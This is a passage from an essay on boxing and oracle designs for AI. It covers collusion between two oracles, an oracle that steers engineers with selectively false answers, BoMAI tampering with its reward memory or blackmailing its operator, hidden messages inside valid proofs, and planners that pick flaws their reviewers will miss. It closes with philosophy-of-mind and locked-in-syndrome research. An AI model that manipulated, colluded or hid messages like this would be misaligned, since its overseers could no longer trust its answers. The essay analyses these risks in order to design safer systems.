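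Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer does not change when people hear the oracle's answer. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. Some questions, such as which research project on a list to fund, need a special test. People can fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

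The reward must also cover only one episode, meaning one answer and its consequences up to a fixed point. If the reward covered many questions, the oracle could give a series of answers that were harmless separately but dangerous together. The same problem can arise with two oracles. Suppose that every 5-bit message is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The builders might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle can send 32 messages, which combine into 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible answers, and the builders have not established that any of these are safe.

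If two halves of a message would together persuade people to release both oracles, each oracle may do best by supplying its half. They might not need to communicate, since two sufficiently capable systems could work out the same message independently. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first oracle's answer, then rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. This works only if people can verify half an answer without the other half.

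A counterfactual oracle can write at any length because it has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but a mistake in the reward scheme would expose them to everything it writes. A low-bandwidth oracle may still have that incentive, but its list of permitted answers limits what it can do. A cautious builder could combine the two designs by allowing only short answers and rewarding only those erased before anyone reads them.

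### Steering with yes and no

An oracle that can only answer yes or no can still convey any message through a series of answers. Someone could ask whether the first bit of a certain program is 1, then ask about the second bit, and eventually have the whole program. Limiting each answer therefore does not stop users who want to get round the limit. Careful users have no reason to ask such questions, so the example does not show that an oracle could trick them.

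However, ordinary questions can have a similar effect. Suppose that engineers design a power station by asking 20 questions of the form "Is this version safer than that one?", each depending on the previous answers. The answers select one of about a million designs. An oracle that preferred a particular design could tell the truth whenever the engineers were able to check, and otherwise give whichever answer led towards that design. If they could check 15 of the answers, the other five would still let it choose among up to 32 designs. No single answer would look suspicious, and if the engineers discovered a false one, it would look like an honest mistake.

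The engineers could reset the oracle after each question. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists this among proposed control methods, as a way to prevent long-term manipulation. The engineers could also fix all 20 questions in advance, so that no answer affects which question comes next, but they then couldn't follow up on what they learn.

Resets are less effective than they appear, because the engineers remember the earlier answers and their later questions reflect them. A fresh copy of the oracle with the same preference could infer from the twelfth question how far the design had got and carry on from there. Single-episode rewards address the problem more directly, since they give the oracle no reason to sacrifice accuracy now for a better outcome later. With both measures in place, the argument for long-term steering works only if training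 has produced an oracle that cares about something beyond its current reward. Even an oracle that cares only about its current reward can still give a self-confirming answer to a single question, unless the builders also remove that incentive.

### A boxed agent with short-term rewards

Some tasks need more than one answer. A scientist working with an AI system on a proof or a drug may want hours of discussion before acting on anything. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) extends the single-episode idea to this case with a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI.

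BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward for the current episode. That reward is settled before anything it has said can affect the outside world, so taking over the world would not increase it.

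Besides preventing leaks, the room is meant to remove any reasons the system may have to get out, whereas an ordinary box only tries to contain it.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and BoMAI has to learn from experience what its reward is. It might come to model its reward as whatever number the memory finally contains. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one.

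They solve this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, each extra unit halves the weight. A model in which the reward depends on outside events has to track those events as well as the room, which should take more memory than a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

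The results depend on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that BoMAI considers, and the behaviour of its human mentor is among the policies that it considers. The mentor is a person, separate from the operator, who sometimes takes over and chooses its actions.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards depend on BoMAI's influence outside the room uses more memory than the true model.
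- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption is enough to prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and that it hands over to the mentor less and less often. Together, the assumptions also imply a safety theorem. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a model in which influencing the outside world cannot increase its current reward.

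The BoMAI proof is a rare example of a proof that an agent can be generally capable without an incentive to seek outside power. However, it guarantees nothing about any particular episode, including the first thousand. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world, but they offer this only as intuition. BoMAI also could not run on any real computer, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, which is far from showing that the assumption holds for models of the real world.

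BoMAI also has a reason to please the operator rather than to be right. Asked to solve a problem, it will look for the most convincing solution, which will be correct only if the operator is good at spotting errors. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty solution and improve their methods, perhaps by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal. But this assumes that people find the fault before the solution does serious harm. An agent's indifference to the outside world removes any reason to sabotage a bridge, but also any reason to warn people that its convincing design will collapse.

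BoMAI might also try to blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside the room unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can affect the outside only through what the operator does after leaving the room. An operator who received a threat could do nothing on its behalf. This is a good answer if the operator recognises the threat and has not already agreed to help.

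### Checking answers before using them

All these designs work better if someone can check an answer before acting on it. How much checking helps depends on the question. If an oracle gives the factors of a large number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to verify the answer almost at once, however hard they were to find. Checking a new drug takes years of trials. Checking advice on foreign policy may be impossible even after the event, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. People are also bad at spotting false claims in plausible text, as participants in the persuasion experiments were.

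*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in a journal in 2021), argues that no program can do this checking in general. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure solves it in every case.

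Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always determine whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

The proof is correct but narrower than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but not one that sometimes returns "cannot tell" and blocks whatever it cannot approve. Such a checker might never let a harmful program through, although it would also block some useful ones.

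The proof also does not apply to finite lists. If a low-bandwidth oracle has 32 allowed answers, the correct verdicts in a given situation form a table with 32 entries, and some simple program prints that table. Similarly, anyone can decide whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Finding the 32 correct verdicts may be extremely hard, but the difficulty comes from predicting how people and machines will react.

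Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligent machine would be too general for this because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious obstacle to verifying the machine itself. But someone receiving an oracle's answer has to judge only that answer, which may be a single word, and doesn't have to predict everything the oracle might say. The impossibility result becomes relevant again if the answer is a program that somebody intends to run. In that case, a cautious receiver could insist on a proof that the program is safe.

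### Answers that come with proofs

In mathematics, such proofs are already possible. Sarma and Hay describe interactive theorem provers, programs that verify every step of a proof from a fixed set of axioms. They contrast them with computer algebra systems, which calculate answers without necessarily proving them. Engineers have mostly used theorem provers for critical software and computer chips, because writing a proof in such detail was often harder than doing the mathematics on paper.

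AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Readers of a Lean proof do not have to trust the system that wrote it, whereas they still depend on human experts to find errors in an ordinary proof written in words and symbols.

A proof checker certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms by permitted steps, regardless of the author's intelligence or motives. An invalid proof written by a brilliant and dishonest system should fail unless the checker has a bug. Checkers are therefore usually built around a small core that people can inspect closely. A proof may also add its own axioms, so a careful reader checks which ones it uses.

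The checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the requester forgot to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Such omissions are harder to notice in longer statements, and a system trying to exploit them would search for them. People are therefore much safer writing the statement themselves than accepting one from the oracle.

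A valid proof can also carry a hidden message. Most theorems have many proofs, which differ in the order of their steps and the names of their variables. If the author has 1,000 independent choices between two equally valid alternatives, the proof can carry 1,000 bits unrelated to the theorem. The introduction and commentary in a manuscript can hide even more, and the checker does not examine them.

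The builders could close this route by keeping the proof inside the box, along with a trusted checker. An operator would supply a statement and a time limit, and at the end of that time the box would report only "proved" or "not proved". This is safer than an ordinary yes/no oracle because the system cannot get the checker to report a false statement as proved. However, the system can still withhold a proof it has found. If the operator submits 20 true statements and the system can prove them all, it can choose which to reveal as proved, and there are about a million possible selections. The operator would also lose the ideas in the proofs, which mathematicians often value more than the result.

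Finally, a theorem about the physical world is really about a mathematical model of it. A proof can show that a bridge will bear a certain load if its steel obeys certain equations, but someone still has to check that the builders used that steel. A proof also can't show that publishing a result is wise. A correct proof that a widely used encryption method is easy to break would pass every check and could still do enormous damage as soon as it was published.

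## Searching for a plan and carrying it out

Oracle designs are meant to remove a system's ability, or its reasons, to act on the world while leaving it able to find good answers. They are based on the assumption that finding a plan and carrying it out are separate abilities. These abilities are often separate in everyday life, since an architect can draw a house that somebody else builds. But people use the word "optimisation" for both, and can switch between the two meanings when they argue about AI systems.

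### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. Selection compares explicit candidates and outputs the best one it finds. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard computer method that constructs a candidate, then repeatedly scores and changes it. The method can try any candidate at any time, trying one doesn't make any other better or worse, and only the final choice matters.

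Control means steering the one actual course of events. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which detects its target with sensors and changes direction with actuators. The missile flies only one route, so it can't try a thousand and keep the best. Each turn affects which turns are possible later, and the full result comes too late to change the route.

Suppose a town needs a bridge. A program has a description of the river, a list of prices, and equations for how structures bend and break. It generates a million designs, calculates what each would cost and whether it would carry 40-tonne lorries, and prints the cheapest one that would. This search is an example of selection, whereas building the bridge is an example of control. The builders get only one bridge, and if they notice that a pier is leaning, they straighten it before they add more weight.

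A thermostat is an example of control without selection. It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. It never compares alternatives and doesn't need to, because its designers already knew the right response.

A chess program is a controller, because it can't take back a move and every move affects the result. But it uses selection to choose each move, examining a great many possible continuations. Demski considers such search the best known way to build a powerful controller, though he doesn't think a system must search to resemble an agent. A plant, for example, copes with complicated surroundings without any apparent search through plans.

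Natural selection is harder to classify. Demski counts it as selection because it produces many variants and keeps those that do well. But each generation has to descend from the last, and every trial is a creature that lives or dies. Demski counts a gambler choosing between slot machines as a controller because the gambler has to bear every loss, even though the odds never change. The same reasoning seems to apply to evolution. He says he is somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that it may separate two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. For example, one can analyse a chess program as selection, by asking how well it ranks the moves it examines, or as control, by asking how well it does against a human opponent.

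### In a model or in the world

Wentworth proposed a clearer division in 2021, based on where the candidates are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They could put the rocks on a balance one at a time, throw away any that are too heavy, and keep the best so far. Or they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and search the list the same way. Wentworth calls the first method search in the territory and the second search in a map.

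The spreadsheet takes more work at first, but it can answer later questions that nobody anticipated, such as which rocks add up to 50 kilograms. It can also go wrong in more ways than the balance method, which only requires the balance to work. With the spreadsheet, the scale may drift, somebody may mistype a number, or somebody may pick the wrong rock at the end.

Under this distinction, the bridge program searches a map, while natural selection searches the territory because its candidates are living things. This distinction matters more for boxing than the one between selection and control, because only search in a map can happen entirely inside a box. A boxed agent could still perform selection on the outside world. For example, if a program printed a different slogan for a charity each day and read how much money came in, it would be comparing explicit candidates, but it would be testing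 each one on the public.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) looks at the behaviour of a whole physical system rather than at what goes on inside an optimiser. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. He calls the wide range of starting states the system's basin of attraction.

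His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². With the step size in Flint's code, a guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and then gradually rises to 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 10 while the program is running, it returns to 1.414. If someone changes it to 100, the next guess is about −3,900, and later ones are even further away. Flint overlooks this case, but it illustrates his general point that every basin of attraction has a boundary.

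A team of builders shut in with a blueprint and enough materials is also an optimising system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. A bottle cap is not an optimising system, because it does not bring back water that has escaped.

Flint doesn't require an optimising system to have one part that optimises and another part that gets optimised. A robot moving a vase has these two parts, but a growing tree does not. He compares looking for the optimiser in every such system to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

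While the bridge program runs, it and its computer form an optimising system whose target is a good design stored in memory. The printed design then becomes part of a larger system, along with the builders, their cranes and the river, whose target is a standing bridge. The program could be switched off by then, and its only contribution to the larger system would be the printed design.

None of these accounts is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of a group that studies the theory of agents, states that an optimising system still has no accepted formal definition. Anyone who uses the term in an argument therefore has to specify which sense they mean.

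### The argument for separation

The case for separating planning from action uses the sense of search in a map:

1. A program can search for a good plan entirely inside a model.
2. The search changes nothing outside the program until somebody uses the result.
3. A program can therefore have the power to find plans without acting on the world.

Supporters of boxing usually also want to conclude that such a program would be safe. That conclusion requires the further premise that the danger comes from acting.

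The first premise is true of the bridge program, but a powerful search involves more than working through a list. Suppose that an accurate wind simulation takes an hour for each design, and the program has 1,000 hours. It can't simulate all million designs, so it has to choose which to try, and it can't get back an hour spent on a bad one. Demski points out that choosing which designs to simulate is a control problem. The program is therefore controlling its own calculations as well as selecting among bridges. Some search algorithms build a model of where good candidates are likely to be, and could plan their next tests by searching that model.

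This shows that removing a system's actuators doesn't remove everything agent-like about it, though it doesn't refute the premise, because the calculations are inside the box. A program that has to ration 1,000 hours of computer time could find better designs with 2,000, so it would benefit from influence over the people who allocate that time. The bridge program can't pursue that influence because it can only choose among bridge designs and simulations to run. A more general planner might not be so limited.

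How a program searches also affects what it finds out. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (2026), which is mostly about human thinking, warns that people who avoid exploring unpleasant futures may be unprepared for problems they could have predicted. As one remedy, it suggests running through the possibilities many times, choosing at random wherever the outcome is uncertain. If the bridge program saved time by ignoring winters in which ice blocks the river, it might print a design that ice would destroy. The town could guard against this by having a separate program, which has no part in choosing the design, predict how it might fail.

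The results of a search also depend on the accuracy of its model. Suppose that 1,000 bridge designs can each carry 40 tonnes, but the model's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The highest estimate will be about 46.5 tonnes on average, and a program looking for the strongest bridge would print the design with that estimate. It would have found the model's largest overestimate, and comparing more designs would tend to find a larger one.

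*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, considers when planning has to be replaced by steering. A school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it and has to choose between plans instead. Someone who already runs the company mostly keeps it on course by making corrections. A planner would therefore be most useful at the start, and somebody would have to take over later.

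One reader replied that the student's choice is also control, since the student can have only one career. The reader thought the real difference is how large a gap a model has to cover between the test and the real event. A dancer who performs six dances for a coach and lets the coach choose relies on a model only for the difference between the coach's taste and a judge's, while one who picks a dance before learning any of them relies on a model for much more. This seems the more useful way to judge a boxed planner. The gap is small for the equations for an ordinary road bridge on solid rock but large for those for a record-breaking bridge on mud, whose builders will have to correct much more as they go.

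Ngo also suggests that people get their criteria for selection from another process of control, in which they keep adjusting their lives to fit their idea of who they are. If so, even a person's choice between plans is part of a larger process of control. The bridge program gets its criteria from the town, which is a good reason to think of it as only a planner. A system that also decided what counted as a good bridge would be harder to describe that way.

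The second premise is true almost by definition if the box doesn't leak. But the printed design differs from a random one, which would probably fall down if anyone built it. The program chose this design from a million because of the effects building it would have, so it has already selected some of those effects before anyone builds anything.

However, it has selected only the effects in its model. Suppose the cheapest design has thick piers, which narrow the river and would flood a village upstream in a wet spring. The model doesn't include the village, so flooding it doesn't count against the design.

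An engineer who checks this design may notice the village and ask for thinner piers. She is then selecting a design herself, using a criterion that the program lacked. If a builder instead follows the design blindly, the village floods. The program did the same thing in both cases. It optimised in the sense of selecting a design inside a model, but it did not control the construction, because it received no measurements and made no corrections.

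The difference is in the larger system that includes the readers of the design. The engineer corrects faulty designs, so many of them still lead to a sound bridge, while the system with the blind builder moves towards whatever is on the paper. Flint calls a system "retargetable" if a tiny physical change can give it a new target while leaving it an optimising system. In his example, a few memory cells determine where a robot puts a vase. The builder's sheet of paper has the same role, so the program can set the target of the whole system without steering any of the work.

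The program would also control the construction if the builder typed in measurements every evening and followed its new instructions the next morning. The builder would then serve as the program's sensors and actuators.

| Arrangement | Selects a design in a model | Sets the builders' target | Controls the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer checks the design | yes | only if she approves it | no |
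| Builder follows it blindly | yes | yes | no |
| Builder also reports back every day | yes | yes | yes |

The argument's conclusion is correct for the first two arrangements, because in both the program finds a plan without carrying it out. But the second arrangement still floods the village, so separating the search from the action is not enough to make the program safe.

### Whether the danger is in the plan

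Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in online conversations in September 2021. Ngo suggested a system that could make much better plans than any human but would only write them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. He argued that if a system designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. That person is in the same position as the blind builder.

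Ngo then proposed a planner for hypothetical situations. Given a situation and a goal, it would print a plan that led from one to the other. He argued that such a system would reason about consequences without choosing its outputs to bring them about. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that the system might be less dangerous. But he replied that anyone could make it dangerous, without changing its internals, by giving it a description of the real world. The bridge program, for example, works the same way for an imaginary river as for a real one. He also doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system whose goals were limited to hypothetical problems.

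Nate Soares, who moderated the conversations, tried to restate Yudkowsky's point as "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition", where consequentialism means choosing things for their consequences. He imagined a written plan for starting a company that would make almost anyone who followed it rich. To work despite clever competitors and bad luck, the plan would have to include ways to recognise and get round obstacles. It would be powerful even if nothing resembling an agent had written it.

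The bridge design is much less powerful in this sense because it contains no instructions for dealing with opponents. The company plan is more like the rod-balancing device described earlier, since its author has written out a controller that the reader only has to run. Soares's point is therefore strongest for plans that include responses to whatever might happen.

However, a plan's power doesn't determine its goal. Soares acknowledges this, and regards the fact that a powerful plan could serve any goal as the reason to worry. The bridge program's plan floods the village because the program's criteria leave the village out, but the program isn't trying to hide the flood from the engineer. A program that was would be much more dangerous, even if it printed the same kind of document.

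Suppose that the engineer catches 99% of dangerous faults. If a program selects designs only for strength and cost, its faults are no more likely than others to be ones she misses, so about one in 100 gets through. But a program that selects for faulty designs she will approve, and can predict her checks, could search 1,000 faulty designs and print one of the ten or so she would miss. Her checks would be almost useless against it. One answer to Yudkowsky's question about where the safety would come from is therefore that a planner is safer if it selects plans without regard to how they affect their readers. Even then, an engineer who relied on the same equations as the program would miss many of its mistakes.

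It is easy to lose this advantage by accident. Suppose that the engineer rejects a faulty design, the program prints another faulty one, and they continue until she approves something. The process as a whole now selects for designs that get past her. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Neither the program nor its designers need to have intended to deceive her.

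Ngo asked whether training could produce systems that spent 99% of their time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system capable of designing microscopic machines. To be safe, he said, such a system would have to spend so little time on harming its operators that it never completed the thought. He also expected the ability to solve the problem and the ability to manipulate people to develop together, and compared separating them to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thought the first methods people found were unlikely to achieve this, though he didn't say it was impossible.

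Ngo also suggested training systems to give only short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how much searching a system has to do to find the plan. A program that just prints "go save the world" is safe but useless. The amount of searching is a good test for many proposals, but it doesn't rule out every useful short answer. Finding the name of the right ammonia catalyst might take an enormous search, yet chemists can test the catalyst in a small reactor before building a plant.

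Ngo's main reason for optimism was that humans evolved in conditions that rewarded seeking power, whereas training on mathematics or science would reward it much less. He cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning but lost track of longer tasks. That example is weaker now that leading AI systems routinely act through software tools. Their use of tools supports Yudkowsky's warning that a planner may need only a small change to become an agent, though it doesn't show that agency appears by itself, because companies deliberately trained and equipped these systems to act.

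The two came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a system could become superhuman at formal proofs without being much of an agent, and said he would switch to that approach at once if a proof alone could save the world. He considered science more dangerous because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and often planning experiments. Analysing data that the system had no part in producing would fall in between. A boxed planner is therefore harder to separate from action the more it has to ask people to find things out, rather than working from a complete model.

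People may also be poor at judging a plan in advance. *Control vs Selection* tentatively suggests that civilisation mostly changes by control, like someone who starts building a house and alters it along the way, and has no good mechanisms for choosing between complete blueprints. If that is right, people would be safer following a boxed system's plan in stages and stopping when something unexpected happened. But they would then want to report this to the system and ask what to do next. Each time they followed its advice, it would gain some of the control that the box was meant to deny it.

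## Whether a mind can form and last without acting

A system that only plans has to think without acting. Whether a mind can do this involves three questions: is a mind that never acts conceivable, can a mind go on thinking after it loses the power to act, and could a mind become intelligent without ever having acted? The answers may differ. For example, Beethoven went on composing after he became deaf, but that doesn't show that someone born deaf could have learned to compose.

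Acting here means outward behaviour, including speech and eye movements. Doing a sum in one's head is also an action in a sense, and a mind probably needs to direct its own attention to make progress on a hard problem. But neither paralysis nor a box removes this inner control.

### Whether a mind without action is conceivable

According to logical behaviourism, a theory from the 1930s, all talk about minds is really talk about how people behave or would behave. "John is in pain" would mean something like "John is groaning, or would say yes if someone asked whether it hurt". If the theory is right, a mind with no behaviour at all is a contradiction, like a married bachelor.

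In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argues against the theory by comparing pain to a disease. Doctors once knew polio only by its symptoms, but the word never meant the symptoms. After researchers discovered the virus, doctors could say that some patients with every symptom did not have polio and that others with no symptoms did. Putnam argues that pain is likewise the usual cause of groaning, and that a cause can exist without its usual effects.

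He then imagines "super-spartans", who believe it is wrong to show pain. After years of training they never wince or cry out, and they mention pain only in a pleasant voice. "Super-super-spartans" go further and pretend not to know what pain is. One of them might be thinking that he can't stand another minute and that a scream would disgrace his family, but nobody watching could tell. If this story is coherent, the fact that someone is in pain implies nothing about how they behave.

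A behaviourist might answer that the story is meaningless, because nobody could distinguish these people from people who feel nothing. Putnam replies that behaviour isn't the only evidence. Suppose human brains gave off waves that a simple code turned into English sentences matching what people were thinking. If the same code turned the waves from a super-super-spartan's brain into complaints about pain, chance would be a very poor explanation. This was science fiction when Putnam wrote it, but brain implants can now do something similar by decoding words that a person is trying to say.

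The super-spartans suppress their pain behaviour by an effort of will, but they still talk, work and bring up children. Putnam's story therefore separates a single mental state from the behaviour that usually expresses it. It does not separate a whole mind from action.

The super-spartan example may not even separate pain from dispositions, which are tendencies that appear only under the right conditions. A sugar lump in a plastic wrapper is soluble, although it won't dissolve while wrapped. *Brains and Behavior* includes a super-spartan who gives up his ideology and starts to groan like anyone else, which suggests that he had the tendency all along. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, most behaviourists claimed only that a state of mind makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. The super-spartans are consistent with that claim.

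In his book *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and may hope for sun and believe that it will rain. But they have nothing like muscles, and not even a disposition to do anything about the weather or anything else.

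Strawson criticised what he called "neobehaviourism", the assumption that having a mind partly consists in a link to outward behaviour. This assumption outlived logical behaviourism. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes functionalism as the view that a mental state is a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states, given certain inputs and existing mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that the most widely held theory of desire also relies on action. On that theory, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get tea.

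A supporter of the action theory can reply that the Weather Watchers only wish for sunshine and do not want it. This reply saves the theory mostly by changing what we call the Weather Watchers' attitude, since they would still prefer one kind of weather to another.

Belief is harder to explain away like this. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023), holds that a belief is just a set of dispositions to behave, think and feel. A Weather Watcher who believes that it will rain is disposed to infer that the ground will get wet and to feel surprised if the sky clears, so it would have much, though not all, of what makes up a belief. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that including dispositions to think and feel does not save the theory.

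Strawson thought that wanting something is essentially connected to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with him that wanting is not a disposition to act, but asks why feelings should be any more essential. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure too. They still set a standard, such as "let it be sunny", and notice whether the weather meets it. Roughley concedes that we might not call this wanting in the everyday sense. He thinks they must still be capable of belief, because a creature can't want something to be so without some idea of things being so. A Disaffected Weather Watcher is probably close to what many people imagine an oracle with goals to be.

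Ordinary paralysis does not turn a person into a Weather Watcher. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that paralysed people keep their dispositions to act, and that their situation is frustrating partly because those dispositions lead to no action. He also endorses Strawson's rule that the conditions which trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without that rule, a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, since it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover. Repairing a nerve lets a person act on tendencies they already have, whereas a Weather Watcher has no such tendencies.

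Boxed systems can differ in the same way. If a system would use a robot arm to pursue its goals once connected to one, it resembles a paralysed person, and its safety depends on the missing connection. If it would go on thinking and leave the arm alone, it resembles a Weather Watcher. Cutting cables can produce only the paralysed kind of system.

The Weather Watchers are good evidence that the idea of a mind doesn't include action, at least for those who find the story coherent, but they aren't evidence about how such a mind could arise. Natural selection probably wouldn't have produced them, because it favours beliefs and desires only through their effects on what creatures do. Engineers don't have that limitation, but they still need some way to give knowledge to a mind that can't go and find things out.

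### Whether thought outlasts movement

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist John B. Watson proposed that thinking is mostly silent speech, with tiny movements of the tongue and throat. If he was right, paralysing someone's muscles should stop most of their thinking.

Scott Smith, an anaesthetist, underwent such paralysis in 1947, in an experiment with Hugh Brown, James Toman and Louis Goodman. They wanted to know whether curare, a paralysing drug that surgeons had begun to use, also dulled the mind. Smith took no anaesthetic and received about two and a half times the dose that stops a person from breathing, while his colleagues kept him alive with artificial respiration. He signalled answers to questions for as long as he could move any muscle. After the drug wore off, he accurately described what had happened while he was completely paralysed, and said his mind had been clear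 throughout.

This is strong evidence against the idea that thinking consists of muscle movements, even though it comes from a single person. It doesn't refute every version of Watson's theory. Curare acts where nerves meet muscles, so Smith's brain could still send commands to his tongue and throat. Someone could argue that silent speech consists of those commands, whether or not the muscles move. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a person can think without trying to move. It was also short, and Smith knew he would recover.

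People with locked-in syndrome stay paralysed for years. Caroline Schnakers and colleagues (2008) adapted tests of memory, attention, reasoning and vocabulary so that ten such patients could answer with their eyes. Brainstem damage usually causes the syndrome, and patients with damage only there performed about as well as healthy people. Those who did worse tended to have damage elsewhere in the brain, which could explain their lower scores even if paralysis had no effect.

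The sample is small, and it excludes anyone who couldn't communicate well enough to take the tests. Still, the results suggest that an adult can lose almost all movement for a long time without losing the ability to think. But patients who answer with their eyes still have an output channel, so their results don't show what happens when that channel closes completely.

Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer (2008) proposed that losing this last channel might matter a great deal. They reviewed 35 severely ill patients who had trained with brain-computer interfaces, 29 of whom had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease. Among patients who could still communicate, the degree of paralysis made no difference to how well they controlled an interface. But none of the seven patients who were completely locked in managed even to answer yes or no.

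Kübler and Birbaumer suggested an explanation based on how animals learn. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever will gradually stop pressing if the food stops coming. Psychologists call this extinction. A completely locked-in person may try thousands of times to ask for a drink, and each time nothing happens. Carers still provide food and comfort, but not in response to anything the person intends. Goal-directed thinking might then gradually stop, as the rat's pressing does, even if the person could still hear and feel.

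The hypothesis implies that thinking needs results to continue, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to separate thought from action. But the seven failures have other possible explanations. The patients may have been asleep or drowsy during many of the trials, and it is hard to tell when someone who can't move is awake. ALS can also damage parts of the brain involved in planning. Most of the interfaces relied on weak electrical signals from the scalp, which even healthy people need practice to control. When an interface produces no output, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the patient has stopped trying or the machine has failed to detect the attempt.

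Thinking also has results of its own. Someone who works out a sum gets an answer, and someone who tries to remember a tune may succeed. These small successes might keep a person thinking when nothing outside responds. The analogy with the rat holds only if all the rewards for thinking come from outside the mind.

A later patient provides more direct evidence. Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues (2022) implanted two sets of electrodes in the brain of a 34-year-old man with ALS, soon after he could no longer communicate with his eyes. A computer turned the activity of his neurons into a tone, and he learned to make it higher or lower. The computer read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he raised the tone for yes or lowered it for no. He spelled about one character a minute, less than half as fast as Bauby. He asked for particular foods and changes to his position in bed,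 and used the system to talk to his young son.

These are goals, and he pursued them one letter at a time, so goal-directed thinking doesn't always end when a person becomes completely locked in. One case can't show how common such survival is. Nor can this one show whether it would last through ten years without an answer, because the man had the implant for almost the whole time. He also produced intelligible text on fewer than half of the days he used the speller. It is hard to know whether he was too tired on the other days, the signal was too poor or his attention had failed.

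Earlier work from the same group is a reason for extra caution. In 2017, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes/no questions through a cap that measured blood oxygen in the brain using light. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and found no support for the claim. In 2019 the German Research Foundation found scientific misconduct, including incomplete records of the patients' sessions, and the journal *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper and a follow-up. Chaudhary and Birbaumer disputed the findings.

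The retracted papers can't count as evidence that completely locked-in people can think or communicate. The 2022 result relies on a different method, and whole sentences are much less likely to be noise than yes-or-no answers. If random signals chose each letter from an alphabet of 26, the chance of spelling a particular four-letter word would be about one in 457,000. But readers can find meaning in garbled text that isn't there, so a similar result from an independent group would make the case much stronger.

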